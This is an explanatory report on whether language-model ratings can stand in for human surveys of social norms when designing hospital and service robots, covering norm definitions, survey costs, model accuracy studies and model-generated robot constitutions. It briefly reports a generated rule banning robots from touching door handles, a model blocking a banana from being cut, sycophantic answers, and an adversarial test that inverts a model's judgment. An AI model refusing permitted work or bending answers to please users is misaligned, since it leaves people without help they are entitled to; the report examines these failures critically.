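# Whether language-model outputs can replace human surveys of norms in robot design

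## Norms, norm surveys and language-model outputs

A robot that works among people has to follow some of the unwritten rules of the place where it works. The established method is for researchers to survey people about what is appropriate there and for engineers to build the answers into the robot. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer another method. They can answer almost any survey question within seconds, and for some questions their answers are close to what a survey finds. Researchers disagree about how much of the surveying these models can replace.

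A hospital delivery robot's sensors cannot measure which of its possible actions is appropriate. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes such robots as running between clinical departments and laboratories, pharmacies, storage areas and sterile processing. If a robot carrying samples down a corridor meets a nurse coming the other way with a patient in a bed, and there isn't room for both, it can stop, back out, pull into an open doorway and wait, or keep moving and leave the nurse to steer around it. The corridor tests in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) include backing out and waiting in a doorway.

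A robot that always gives way to people will sometimes do the wrong thing. Mirsky and Shpiro point out in *Recognition and Identification of Intentional Blocking in Social Navigation* that a member of staff may step in front of a delivery robot on purpose, to type in a new request, and the robot should then stay put or even come closer. Setting robots to take priority has also caused trouble. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, decided in 2006 to bring in 21 transport robots, and according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021), they could at first override every other user and take over a lift. One nurse told researchers that she had to get out in the basement with a patient from recovery and wait there until the robot had finished.

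One answer may not hold even within a single building. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot and found that people in its medical and post-partum units responded to it very differently. A press account of Mutlu's research, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes one person as saying of the robot, "It doesn't have the manners we teach our children." It reports that the same default manners suited the relaxed post-natal ward but came across as demanding on the busier oncology ward.

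### Norms and settings

A norm is a community's shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given setting. A setting is a kind of place and occasion with its own norms, such as a hospital ward or a classroom. A hospital corridor may well count as one setting at visiting time and another during an emergency.

For robots, the most worked-out version of the definition comes from Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. They treat a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community demand this of each other and in fact do it. They write it as

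$$N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

where $S$ is the community, $C$ the context and $A$ the action. $D_f$ is the demand, with a force $f$ that can run from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription), and $P$ is prevalence, the extent to which people obey. In the corridor, $S$ might be the staff of one ward, $C$ an oncoming bed and $A$ giving way. The demand condition keeps mere habits out. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anybody else, whereas people do expect each other to queue for the coffee.

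A designer can easily confuse what people do, what they approve of, and what they believe others approve of. Behavior is the easiest of these to observe and probably the most misleading. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that pedestrians typically step aside, slow down or change direction for a sidewalk delivery robot while the robot holds its course. An engineer who inferred a norm from this behavior would conclude that people ought to yield to robots. But one shop owner in the study recalled that a robot honked at him to make him move, and the nurse at St. Olavs yielded too, with no sign that she approved. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives two more reasons why observation isn't enough. Common behavior doesn't always follow a norm. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it,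 but only standing in line follows a norm. Also, when people comply with a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe.

What people approve of can also differ from what they think others approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates "personal normative beliefs", what someone thinks people ought to do, from "normative expectations", what someone thinks *others* think people ought to do. In its example, every landlord surveyed said yes to renting to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. The entry notes that often only the belief about others affects behavior. On a ward, each nurse could easily think the robot should wait for the bed while assuming that colleagues don't mind squeezing past. The same nurses could then give different answers to "Should the robot wait?" and "Would your colleagues say it should wait?"

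### How researchers ask people

Norm elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or rate the norms of a setting. Malle and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with the designer specifying the robot's role and the community in which it will work. In their experiments, a "context" is a picture of a scene in which a person has a particular role, such as a waitress in a restaurant.

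The next step is free-listing, in which people name, unprompted, what one should or should not do in a setting. Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each person four pictures from a set of eight. Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type whatever came to mind. Some listed only what one is "supposed to do here" and the others only what one is "not allowed to do here". Two research assistants then merged answers that meant the same thing ("read", "read a book"), counted how many people had named each norm, and ranked the top ten for each scene.

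People produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, and about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The lists were very specific to the scene. Seventy of the 80 top-ranked prescriptions appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 top-ranked prohibitions. Agreement fell quickly down the ranking. On average, 77% of participants named a scene's top prescription, and about one in five named the tenth.

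The follow-up experiment showed that that drop had more to do with free-listing than with disagreement. The researchers showed 100 people a picture and 14 actions, seven from the top of that scene's own list and seven from the lists of other scenes. Participants answered Yes or No to whether each action was prescribed or, in the other condition, prohibited. They recognized the scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously, but accepted those from other scenes only about half the time. Prohibitions showed the same pattern, though it was weaker and people answered more slowly. So people agree on many norms that they don't think to type in a minute, which matters when comparing a short human list with a long one from a model. Malle and colleagues use the share of Yes answers as their index of prevalence, but this measures whether people recognize a norm, and whether they obey it would have to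 be measured separately.

A Yes or No answer doesn't show how much a norm matters. Malle and colleagues therefore use ordinary words that people order quite consistently by strength, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Other researchers use an appropriateness rating, a number for how acceptable a person finds a behavior in a setting. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a US survey of such ratings as the human benchmark in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. In that survey, 555 participants rated combinations of 37 behaviors and 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations. Ratings like these are what a language model can imitate most directly.

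The results reach the robot through what Malle and colleagues call a Starting Norm Base. Each entry has the form

$$N_k = C_i \mapsto D_f(A_j)$$

which attaches a demand of a certain force to one action in one context: in a patient's room, be quiet. Actions without an entry count as irrelevant to that context, so the robot doesn't have to check every conceivable rule in every room. The robot then has to identify its context, look up the entries for it, and plan a route to its goal that keeps the cost of breaking norms low. Efficiency goes into the same table as one more norm, and Malle and colleagues suggest a force of 0.3 for it as an example. If staff had put letting a bed pass at, say, 0.9, the robot would wait, because holding up the bed costs more than arriving late.

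This table is only a first draft. In a "Norm Learning Game", played first by text and later in virtual reality, the system proposes a plan for a task, and human teachers from the community where it will work correct the plan. The teachers can say that the system has mistaken the context, missed a norm (for instance, that it must ask the chief physician before collecting pain medication), or ranked two actions in the wrong order. Malle and colleagues also tell designers to read nursing manuals and interview the people involved.

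The researchers say that a full test of the method is still to come. In the experiments, online workers looked at pictures of libraries, beaches and restaurants, and the nurse-assistant robot appears in the paper only as an illustration. The pictures also showed a person in the role, and norms for people may not carry over to machines unchanged. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged moves in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They rated the moves as less socially appropriate overall when a language model made them than when a human did, although the most appropriate division stayed the same. This result is about software in an economic game, so it only hints at what nurses expect from a robot, but it suggests that a survey of norms for a robot should mention the robot.

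### Four kinds of model output

"Asking the model" can mean several different things. The prompts below all concern the corridor.

| What the designer asks for | Sample prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | "A nurse is pushing a bed down a narrow hospital corridor. A delivery robot coming the other way does not stop. How appropriate is this, from 0 to 9? Give only the number." | One rating, with no stated population behind it |
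| An estimate of the average human rating | "Imagine that nurses at a Norwegian hospital rated this behavior from 0 to 9. Estimate their average rating." | A prediction about a named group |
| Simulated individual respondents | "You are a 52-year-old night nurse on a cancer ward. How appropriate is this, from 0 to 9?" (then the same question for the next invented person) | A set of artificial ratings, with a spread as well as an average |
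| An open list of norms | "List ten things a delivery robot should or should not do in a hospital corridor." | Proposals, without evidence that anyone holds them |

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?*, asked language models to judge robot behaviour. One of their prompts describes a robot nurse that brings a big present to an ill boy in hospital, and asks how desirable this is on a scale from −5 to 5. They also told the chat models "You are a participant in a research experiment", which brings the task slightly closer to simulating a survey respondent, but they didn't specify the participant's age, job or country.

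When a prompt names no population, it is unclear whose norms a model's ratings reflect. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had four models rate 150 everyday scenarios without naming a society, then compared these ratings with the same models' estimates for 90 named societies. In three of the four models, the unlabelled ratings were closest to the estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. A designer in Trondheim who leaves the population out of the prompt may well be getting the model's estimate of American norms.

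A model estimate, in the strict sense, is a language model's prediction of the average rating a named population would give. Its great advantage is that its error can be measured by surveying that population. Strimling and colleagues used a prompt of this kind, asking the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario and to estimate their average rating to two decimals. They put each scenario to the model five times. They acknowledge that their human participants had a different task, since each person gave their own rating rather than predicting an average. They defend the comparison by arguing that an appropriateness rating is mostly a report on a shared norm and only partly a personal preference. This seems reasonable for reading in church. It is less convincing where people misjudge each other, as the landlords did, and there may not yet be much of a shared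 norm for a robot that arrived on the ward last month.

In practice the two wordings may produce similar numbers. Eriksson and colleagues tried both on a subset of 30 scenarios. They asked for a predicted average, and they asked directly how appropriate the behavior was in the named society. The models understated differences between societies with both wordings, which was the main weakness the researchers had already found. The choice of wording mostly affects what a designer can claim about the number.

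Simulated respondents could show how much people disagree, which a single estimate leaves out. Wachowiak and colleagues describe earlier work by Aher and colleagues, who ran the same experiment through a model many times with a different persona in each prompt. Even if the average of the simulated responses matches that of real people, the spread may not.

Asking a model for an open list is the counterpart to free-listing with people. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3, an early large language model, to help build *NORMBANK*, a collection of situational norms. For each of 129 settings, they had the model complete phrases such as "some roles at a casino:" and then list behaviors for each role. They also asked for *unexpected* behaviors, because the model otherwise kept to stereotypical ones. People supplied the rest of the collection's content.

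### Four jobs for a model

People can use the same language-model output for different purposes, and much of the argument about replacing surveys arises because they have different purposes in mind.

The most modest job for a language model is to suggest candidate norms, meaning proposed norms that people have not yet accepted or rejected, for the nurses to go through. The nurses can dismiss a silly suggestion in a few seconds. An omission is more serious, because a norm that is missing from the list may never come up. In NORMBANK, GPT-3 listed behaviors, and workers in the United States described circumstances in which each one would be expected, okay or unexpected. They recorded, for example, that a young child may dance in a hospital waiting room but an adult visiting a dying relative would not. When other people checked a sample of the entries, however, a majority marked only around half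 as fully correct.

A designer can also use a model to pretest questions before taking up the time of a ward's staff. The test may show that "gives way" is ambiguous, or that one scenario is so obvious that every answer will be a 9. The model's ratings don't have to be right for this purpose, since the designer discards them. Wachowiak and colleagues list piloting a new design among the reasons researchers give for using models as stand-in participants.

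A model has a much larger role when its estimates go straight into the robot's table in place of the staff's ratings. If there are no human ratings for the setting at all, this is substitution, the use of model outputs in place of human norm elicitation. If the model does part of the elicitation and people do the rest, the procedure is a hybrid design. Substitution is attractive because surveys are expensive and models have done well on some everyday norms in the United States. The standing objection, which Wachowiak and colleagues attribute to Harding and colleagues, is that findings from a model lack validity until someone tests them on human participants. This objection applies to substitution much more than to a pretest.

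The last job is deciding which norms the robot follows, and more accurate estimates can't settle that. Even if a designer knew the average rating of every group in the hospital exactly, the nurses might want the robot to wait for every bed, while the laboratory staff, who are waiting for the samples, might not. Someone would still have to decide whose ratings count, how to weigh them and how much delay is acceptable. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle says a robot should learn "the norms of its community". That leaves much undecided, because Mutlu and Forlizzi's two units were in the same hospital and responded very differently to the same robot. Hospitals already make such decisions, though they may not think of them as decisions about norms. At Danbury Hospital, one of the sites in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery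 Robots*, the robot has priority access to a service elevator. A language model's estimate of what staff think of that rule would be useful, but it would not give the model, or the designer who prompted it, the authority to make the rule.

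## The case for using model outputs instead of surveys

A designer who leaves every decision about norms to the hospital still has to find out what the staff think, and there is a lot to ask them. The argument for asking a language model instead runs roughly like this:

1. A robot needs norms for a very large number of combinations of setting, behavior and role.
2. Nobody can afford to survey people about all of them.
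3. A language model can rate all of them for very little money.
4. The model's ratings are accurate enough.
5. Human surveys have serious flaws too, so it would be unfair to reject a model for falling short of a perfect survey.
6. Designers may therefore use model outputs in place of surveys.

Language models have done well enough on everyday norms in the United States that the claim about their accuracy cannot be dismissed outright. Readers can check most of the other premises with some arithmetic or by looking at how researchers run surveys.

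### What the ratings would cost

The US survey that Strimling and colleagues used as a benchmark collected 27,750 ratings, or about 50 for each of its 555 items. Putting every item to a model five times, as they did, takes 2,775 queries.

To compare the costs, suppose a participant earns $15 an hour and needs ten minutes for 50 ratings, and the model's developer charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These round numbers are only illustrative, and real prices vary a lot. With 200 tokens in each prompt and ten in each answer, the model would cost about $3.50 and the participants about $1,400, before any recruitment platform fee. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, it would cost about $38.

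Distinguishing between types of people and robots then multiplies the number of items. Staff may want the robot to treat a patient differently from a visitor or a surgeon, and the appropriate behavior for a waist-high delivery cart may differ from that for a humanoid. The table uses 50 human ratings and five model queries for every item.

| Items to rate | Number of items | Participants | Participant pay | Model queries | Model charge |
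|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 behaviors in 15 situations | 555 | 555 | $1,400 | 2,775 | $3.50 |
| The same, for 6 user roles | 3,330 | 3,330 | $8,300 | 16,650 | $21 |
| The same, for 4 types of robot | 13,320 | 13,320 | $33,300 | 66,600 | $83 |
| The same, in 10 communities | 133,200 | 133,200 | $333,000 | 666,000 | $830 |

A large robot manufacturer could pay $33,300 for the survey, and perhaps even $333,000, but finding enough of the right people would be harder. If a ward has 40 nurses, getting even 40 ratings for each of the 13,320 items would require every nurse to rate every item. At ten seconds per rating, that would take each nurse 37 hours, which no hospital would agree to.

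Researchers have run one survey of about this size. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, an international network asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors, such as flirting or eating, in 10 situations, such as being in a library, on a bus or at a funeral. This makes 13,500 combinations of society, behavior and situation. Data collection ran from July 2023 to May 2024. The survey covered things people do, so a company with a new robot would have to run another one.

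The full grid exaggerates the problem, though. Most of its cells describe actions the robot would never perform in that setting, and a norm table like the one Malle and colleagues propose can leave them out. If each of 15 settings has 14 actions worth asking about, there are 210 items, and at the same rates a survey costs about $525. Many of these items don't need splitting by role either, since the robot shouldn't run into anyone, whether patient, visitor or nurse. So the claim that surveys are unaffordable is convincing for a manufacturer that wants one table for every building it might sell to, but much less so for one robot in one hospital.

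A better version of the cost argument is that nobody would have run a survey for most unusual situations anyway. If a cleaning robot meets a school choir rehearsing in a stairwell, the realistic alternative to a model estimate is an engineer's guess or no entry at all, so the estimate only has to be better than the guess. This is a good argument for using models where no survey would be run, but not for skipping a survey where one is feasible.

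### What its advocates claim

Researchers outside robotics also see advantages in replacing human participants with models. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) lists lower cost, easier scaling and fewer ethical concerns among the advantages of using models in psychology experiments. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a fuller defense in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, arguing that models can produce data that researchers may eventually use as if it came from human subjects.

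Supporters' best evidence includes a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 US experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted how much each experimental manipulation would change people's answers. After an adjustment for measurement error, its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the results. Ordinary people's predictions accounted for 84%, which makes the model's result less decisive. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team didn't report how the model did on the results that people found hard to predict. The same question matters for robot norms, because a model adds little if it only predicts norms that engineers already know, such as that a robot shouldn't block a fire exit.

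They also cite Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 individual Americans. The simulations predicted these people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. But each simulation's prompt included the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview with the real person. Paying participants $15 an hour for these interviews would cost roughly $16,000 to $32,000 before any answers were simulated. The very low prices in the table above are for a model given no information about the individuals.

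Anthis and colleagues currently recommend using language models in place of human subjects for pilot studies, where a researcher is still working out the method, and for exploratory studies, where a wrong answer does little harm because someone will check it later. In their view, complete studies without human subjects should wait for progress on five problems: answers that lack human diversity, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. Filling a robot's norm table without asking anyone is much closer to a complete study than to a pilot, because mistakes in the table affect how the robot behaves around people.

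Language models tend to give answers that please the user, a tendency called sycophancy, and a designer can easily trigger it by accident. Anthis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model, "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" and gets a different answer when the two options are swapped. An engineer who asks, "The robot with urgent samples should go first, right?" may likewise get an answer that depends on the wording. The researchers suggest asking the model to predict other people's answers, as an expert would, instead of playing a participant. In the corridor example, the engineer would ask it to predict the nurses' average rating.

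Poor performance on unfamiliar questions and populations is harder to address. Researchers have mostly tested simulations on well-established questions and much-studied populations, such as US adults. Asking Norwegian nurses about a robot in a lift involves a less established question and a less studied population. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to publicly register a model's predictions and human experts' forecasts before collecting the human data. A designer could do this on a small scale by writing down the model's estimates and the head nurse's guesses for 20 corridor situations, then asking the staff.

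### Flaws in human surveys

Defenders of replacing surveys with model outputs are right that the human data is often poor. In the 90-society survey, 55% of participants were students and the average age was 27. Convenience samples like this, made up of the people researchers can reach most easily, are common. These participants have probably spent less time on hospital wards than the patients a delivery robot will encounter there.

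Many participants also don't read the questions. As an attention check, the 90-society survey included a long question with an instruction near the end to tick both "very interested" and "extremely interested". Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. The researchers repeated their analysis on those who passed and report that careless answers don't explain the findings. A designer who takes one number from one society for one item is much less protected, because careless answers may be concentrated in that society or item. Fatigue also limits how many items a person can rate, so each participant rated only a random subset.

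Research on robots has similar problems. Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed more than 250 papers from the field's main conference. Of the studies that reported their sample size, 26% had more than 100 participants. Most participants were adults, which is a serious gap for anyone designing a robot for a school. Several papers didn't fully describe their participants. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models. They found mostly exploratory work, and the set-ups and measures varied so much that a designer would struggle to combine the results.

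Another problem with surveys is that most people have never shared a workplace with a robot, so they have to imagine one to answer questions about what it should do, and they may picture something from a film. The nurse at St. Olavs who lost her lift to a robot could give an informed answer about priority in lifts, but she could hardly have done so before the robots came. Answers also go out of date. When the 90-society team compared its data with a study from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, while the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviors had become less acceptable. Opinions about a new machine could easily change faster than that.

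Participants in online surveys can now also paste the questions into a chatbot. An attention check that tells them to tick two particular boxes may catch a bored human, but a language model can easily follow it. Free-listing is probably even more vulnerable, because typing out norms is tedious and a chatbot can do it instantly. To the extent that participants do this, researchers are paying human rates for model outputs, and might as well query a model directly so that they know which one produced the answers.

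### Whether a poor survey helps the model

These flaws make surveys a weaker standard, but they don't show that models are a better one. They also weaken the evidence that models are accurate, because researchers test a model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with survey averages.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the nurses on a ward would give "the robot does not stop for a bed" an average of 2.0 on the 0–9 scale, and a survey of students gives it 2.8. A model estimates 3.0. A validation study would record an error of only 0.2, but for this ward the estimate is off by a full point. In symbols, if $\hat{m}$ is the model's estimate, $\bar{s}$ the survey average and $\mu$ the average among the people who matter, then

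$$\hat{m}-\mu = (\hat{m}-\bar{s}) + (\bar{s}-\mu).$$

The validation study measures the first bracket, the gap between the model and the survey, but not the second, the gap between the survey and the nurses' views. The two gaps can cancel out. If the model's output had been 2.4, it would have looked worse in the study but been closer to the nurses' views. So a model can be more accurate than the survey used to test it, but the premise that the survey is flawed supports no stronger conclusion. Someone still has to ask the nurses to find out whether the model is more accurate.

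Whether the errors cancel or add up depends partly on whether the model and the survey are biased in the same direction, and there is some reason to think they are. Anthis and colleagues cite several studies in which model answers overrepresented the opinions of wealthy, young and politically liberal people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Student samples also skew young. The overlap is far from complete, since a survey of 90 societies includes many people who are poorly represented on the internet, but designers shouldn't treat a model and a student survey as independent evidence. Participants who use chatbots to answer make this worse, because their answers bring the survey results closer to the model's and make the model look more accurate than it is.

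The flaws also differ in how easily a designer can fix them. If a survey has too few night nurses, the designer can recruit more. Asking the model another hundred times only shows more precisely what that model tends to answer. Telling it to answer as a night nurse may help, but Anthis and colleagues warn that naming a demographic group can push a model toward a stereotype of that group. On balance, the weaknesses of surveys are at least as much a reason to improve surveys as to run fewer of them.

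### Robot constitutions

Robotics researchers already let models write rules for robots. In the most developed example, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generated "robot constitutions", which are lists of rules in plain language. The designer puts a constitution at the start of a model's prompt, and the model then checks whether an instruction to the robot would violate the rules.

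The process starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office, taken by a robot or by a person with a head-mounted camera. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then invents several contexts for the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that forbid the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Context matters because a demolition robot may need to pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the table shouldn't.

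This produces thousands of rules. In the most successful method of combining them, a program goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if it isn't already covered and creates no ethical conflict. A model then invents a situation in which a rule fails, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats. Amending Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, added the idea of minimizing harm, so that a robot surgeon could operate.

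People came in mainly as a check on the results. The researchers collected 1,140 human labels for whether an instruction was undesirable in its context, against a collection of 2.9 million generated instructions. They then measured how often Gemini, with a given constitution, agreed with the labels. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. A selection of the results:

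| Rules given to the model | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A short "good person" rule, amended once by the model | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules inspired by science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

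The headline result is the 84.3% in the last row, and most of the improvement over no constitution comes from the adversary test. A long list of specific rules protects well when someone has tampered with the model's judgment. In normal use, the list raised agreement by about four points, and a two-line rule did slightly better. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison favors the constitutions a little, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

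The science fiction row is the most informative one about norms. Rules inspired by science fiction did almost as well as rules generated from pictures of real homes and offices. Both sets mostly capture things that nearly everyone agrees on, and the benchmark seems to reward that. The benchmark can't show whether a constitution fits a particular ward.

Sermanet and colleagues don't claim that model outputs can replace surveys. Under one generated rule, the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make a delivery robot useless in most buildings, although the researchers note that a healthcare establishment might want a human supervisor present. In a live test, the model blocked the cutting of a banana because it counted as a fragile item. The researchers want people to review and edit every constitution before use, so a hospital that loaded the generated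 rules unchanged would be substituting model outputs for human judgment against their advice. They also expect each organization that deploys a constitution to collect votes from its own users. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, for example, while a hospital needs robots that keep working around people.

The human labels also concerned instructions, so they don't show whether people would endorse the rules themselves. Researchers can ask people this directly. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which covers AI systems in general and not robots, 51 people compared two generated constitutions and another 50 rated individual principles. A similar exercise with 50 hospital staff would cost little compared with a robot.

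Later work from Google DeepMind has concentrated on physical safety. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave the benchmark better human labels. Five people judged each injury scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios when the raters disagreed too much. This filtering is sensible for a question like whether a pill could poison a child, but for norms it would remove the cases where a designer most needs to hear from people, such as whether samples or beds go first.

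Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, it tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls this kind of test necessary but insufficient because it doesn't address what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site.

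## How accurately models estimate norms for people and for robots

The argument for replacing surveys with model outputs depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the model's ratings are accurate enough. The best evidence for this premise comes from everyday norms for people in the United States, where several models' predictions were closer to the average ratings than almost any individual's ratings were. The evidence on norms for robots is older and more limited, and some of it suggests that models that accurately estimate norms for people may not do so for robots.

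### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling and colleagues tested four models against the US survey of 37 behaviors in 15 situations. The survey's 555 participants were recruited in January 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, with the aim of balancing gender, age, education and political ideology. The researchers put the same 555 scenarios to GPT-4.5 in May 2025. OpenAI retired that model in the summer, and in August the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

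The prompt asked for the average US rating to two decimals and explained how to read the scenarios. For example, "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. The researchers averaged the model's five answers to each scenario.

One measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in human averages that a model's estimates account for. It was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.89 for GPT-4.5 and 0.91 for GPT-5. The other is mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the human averages on the 0–9 scale. GPT-4.5 had the lowest error, at 0.68 points, compared with 0.81 for the newer GPT-5.

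GPT-5 could be better on one measure and worse on the other because R², as used here, only reflects how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A model that rated every behavior one point too high would have a perfect R² and a mean absolute error of 1. Which measure matters more depends on how the robot uses the numbers. A uniform shift does no harm if the robot only compares two actions, such as waiting for a bed and squeezing past it, but it changes what the robot does if the robot refuses to do anything rated below 4.

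Estimates given to two decimal places can also look more precise than they are. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, including 1.25, 2.35, 6.75 and 8.75. A designer who saw 6.75 for two actions might conclude that people find them equally appropriate, when the model may just produce that number often.

The paper takes its title from a comparison between the models and individual people. The researchers calculated how far each participant's ratings were, on average, from the group averages. GPT-4.5's error was smaller than that of all 555 participants. People could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and its error was still smaller than that of 553 participants. Without rounding, the other three models had smaller errors than between 98.0% and 99.5% of participants.

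This comparison favors the models, because the participants gave their own ratings and weren't trying to predict the average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* asked 2,046 participants whether they agreed with various statements and whether they thought most other people would. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, but 100% thought that most others would. Scoring these people on their own answers would put 11% of them at odds with the majority, even though all of them knew what the majority thought. Strimling and colleagues suggest that future studies give people and models the same prediction task. People would probably do better on that task than they did in this study, but the study doesn't show by how much.

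The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This limits how much a designer can gain by averaging several models. If four models had equally large but unrelated errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With the average correlation in this study, about 0.49, it would cut the error by only about a fifth. Some of the correlation arises because the study compared all four models with the same slightly inaccurate human averages, but on a rough calculation that explains only about 0.1 of each correlation. So if three models agree that a robot may squeeze past a bed, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

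### How many raters a model is worth

A model's estimate can be closer to a group's average rating than any one person's rating is, but still less accurate than a very small survey. Suppose all the nurses in a hospital would rate "the robot passes a bed without stopping" 3.0 on average. Four of them rate it 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model estimates 3.7. The model is closer to 3.0 than any of the four nurses, but the average of their ratings is exactly 3.0. Some individual ratings are too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels much of the error.

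The respondent equivalent is the number of human raters per item whose average would be as accurate as the model's estimate. Strimling and colleagues don't calculate it, so the rough value below is this report's own calculation from what they published.

The paper gives a median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the average for the whole population. It equals the standard deviation (spread) of individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. This implies that people's ratings of a scenario typically have a standard deviation of $0.32 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about 2.0 points.

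The next step is to express the model's error in the same terms. If errors follow a normal curve centered on zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, so GPT-4.5's 0.68 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.85. Part of this is the survey's fault, because the human averages are themselves a little off. Subtracting the survey's variance leaves the model's own error, and dividing the variance of individual ratings by what is left gives the respondent equivalent:

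$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{(\mathrm{MAE}/0.80)^2 - \mathrm{SE}^2} \approx \frac{2.02^2}{0.85^2 - 0.32^2} \approx 6.6$$

There is a puzzle in the inputs. If 555 people each rate 50 of 555 scenarios, each scenario gets 50 ratings on average, not 40, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With 50 ratings, the same standard error implies a spread of about 2.3 points, and the respondent equivalent rises to 8.2. Leaving out the correction for survey error would lower the two figures to 5.6 and 7.0. A fair summary is that GPT-4.5 was worth about six to eight raters per item. The other models were worth fewer:

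| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants it beat | Raters matched, if 40 per item | Raters matched, if 50 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The models beat similar shares of participants, but by respondent equivalent GPT-4.5 was worth nearly twice as many raters as Claude Sonnet 4. The respondent equivalent also makes the savings easier to judge. At the illustrative pay rate used earlier, about five cents per rating, six to eight ratings for each of the 555 scenarios would cost roughly $170 to $220, compared with about $3.50 for the model. For a single ward's table of 210 items, the ratings would cost about $60 to $85. A full survey of 40 or 50 raters per item is about two and a half times as accurate as GPT-4.5.

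The estimate is rough and probably a little too high. The model made a few errors of more than three points, more of them than a normal curve would produce, so its typical error is larger than the formula assumes. Careless participants also raise the estimate, because their random answers increase the spread of individual ratings. Each rater is then less informative, and the model is equivalent to more of them.

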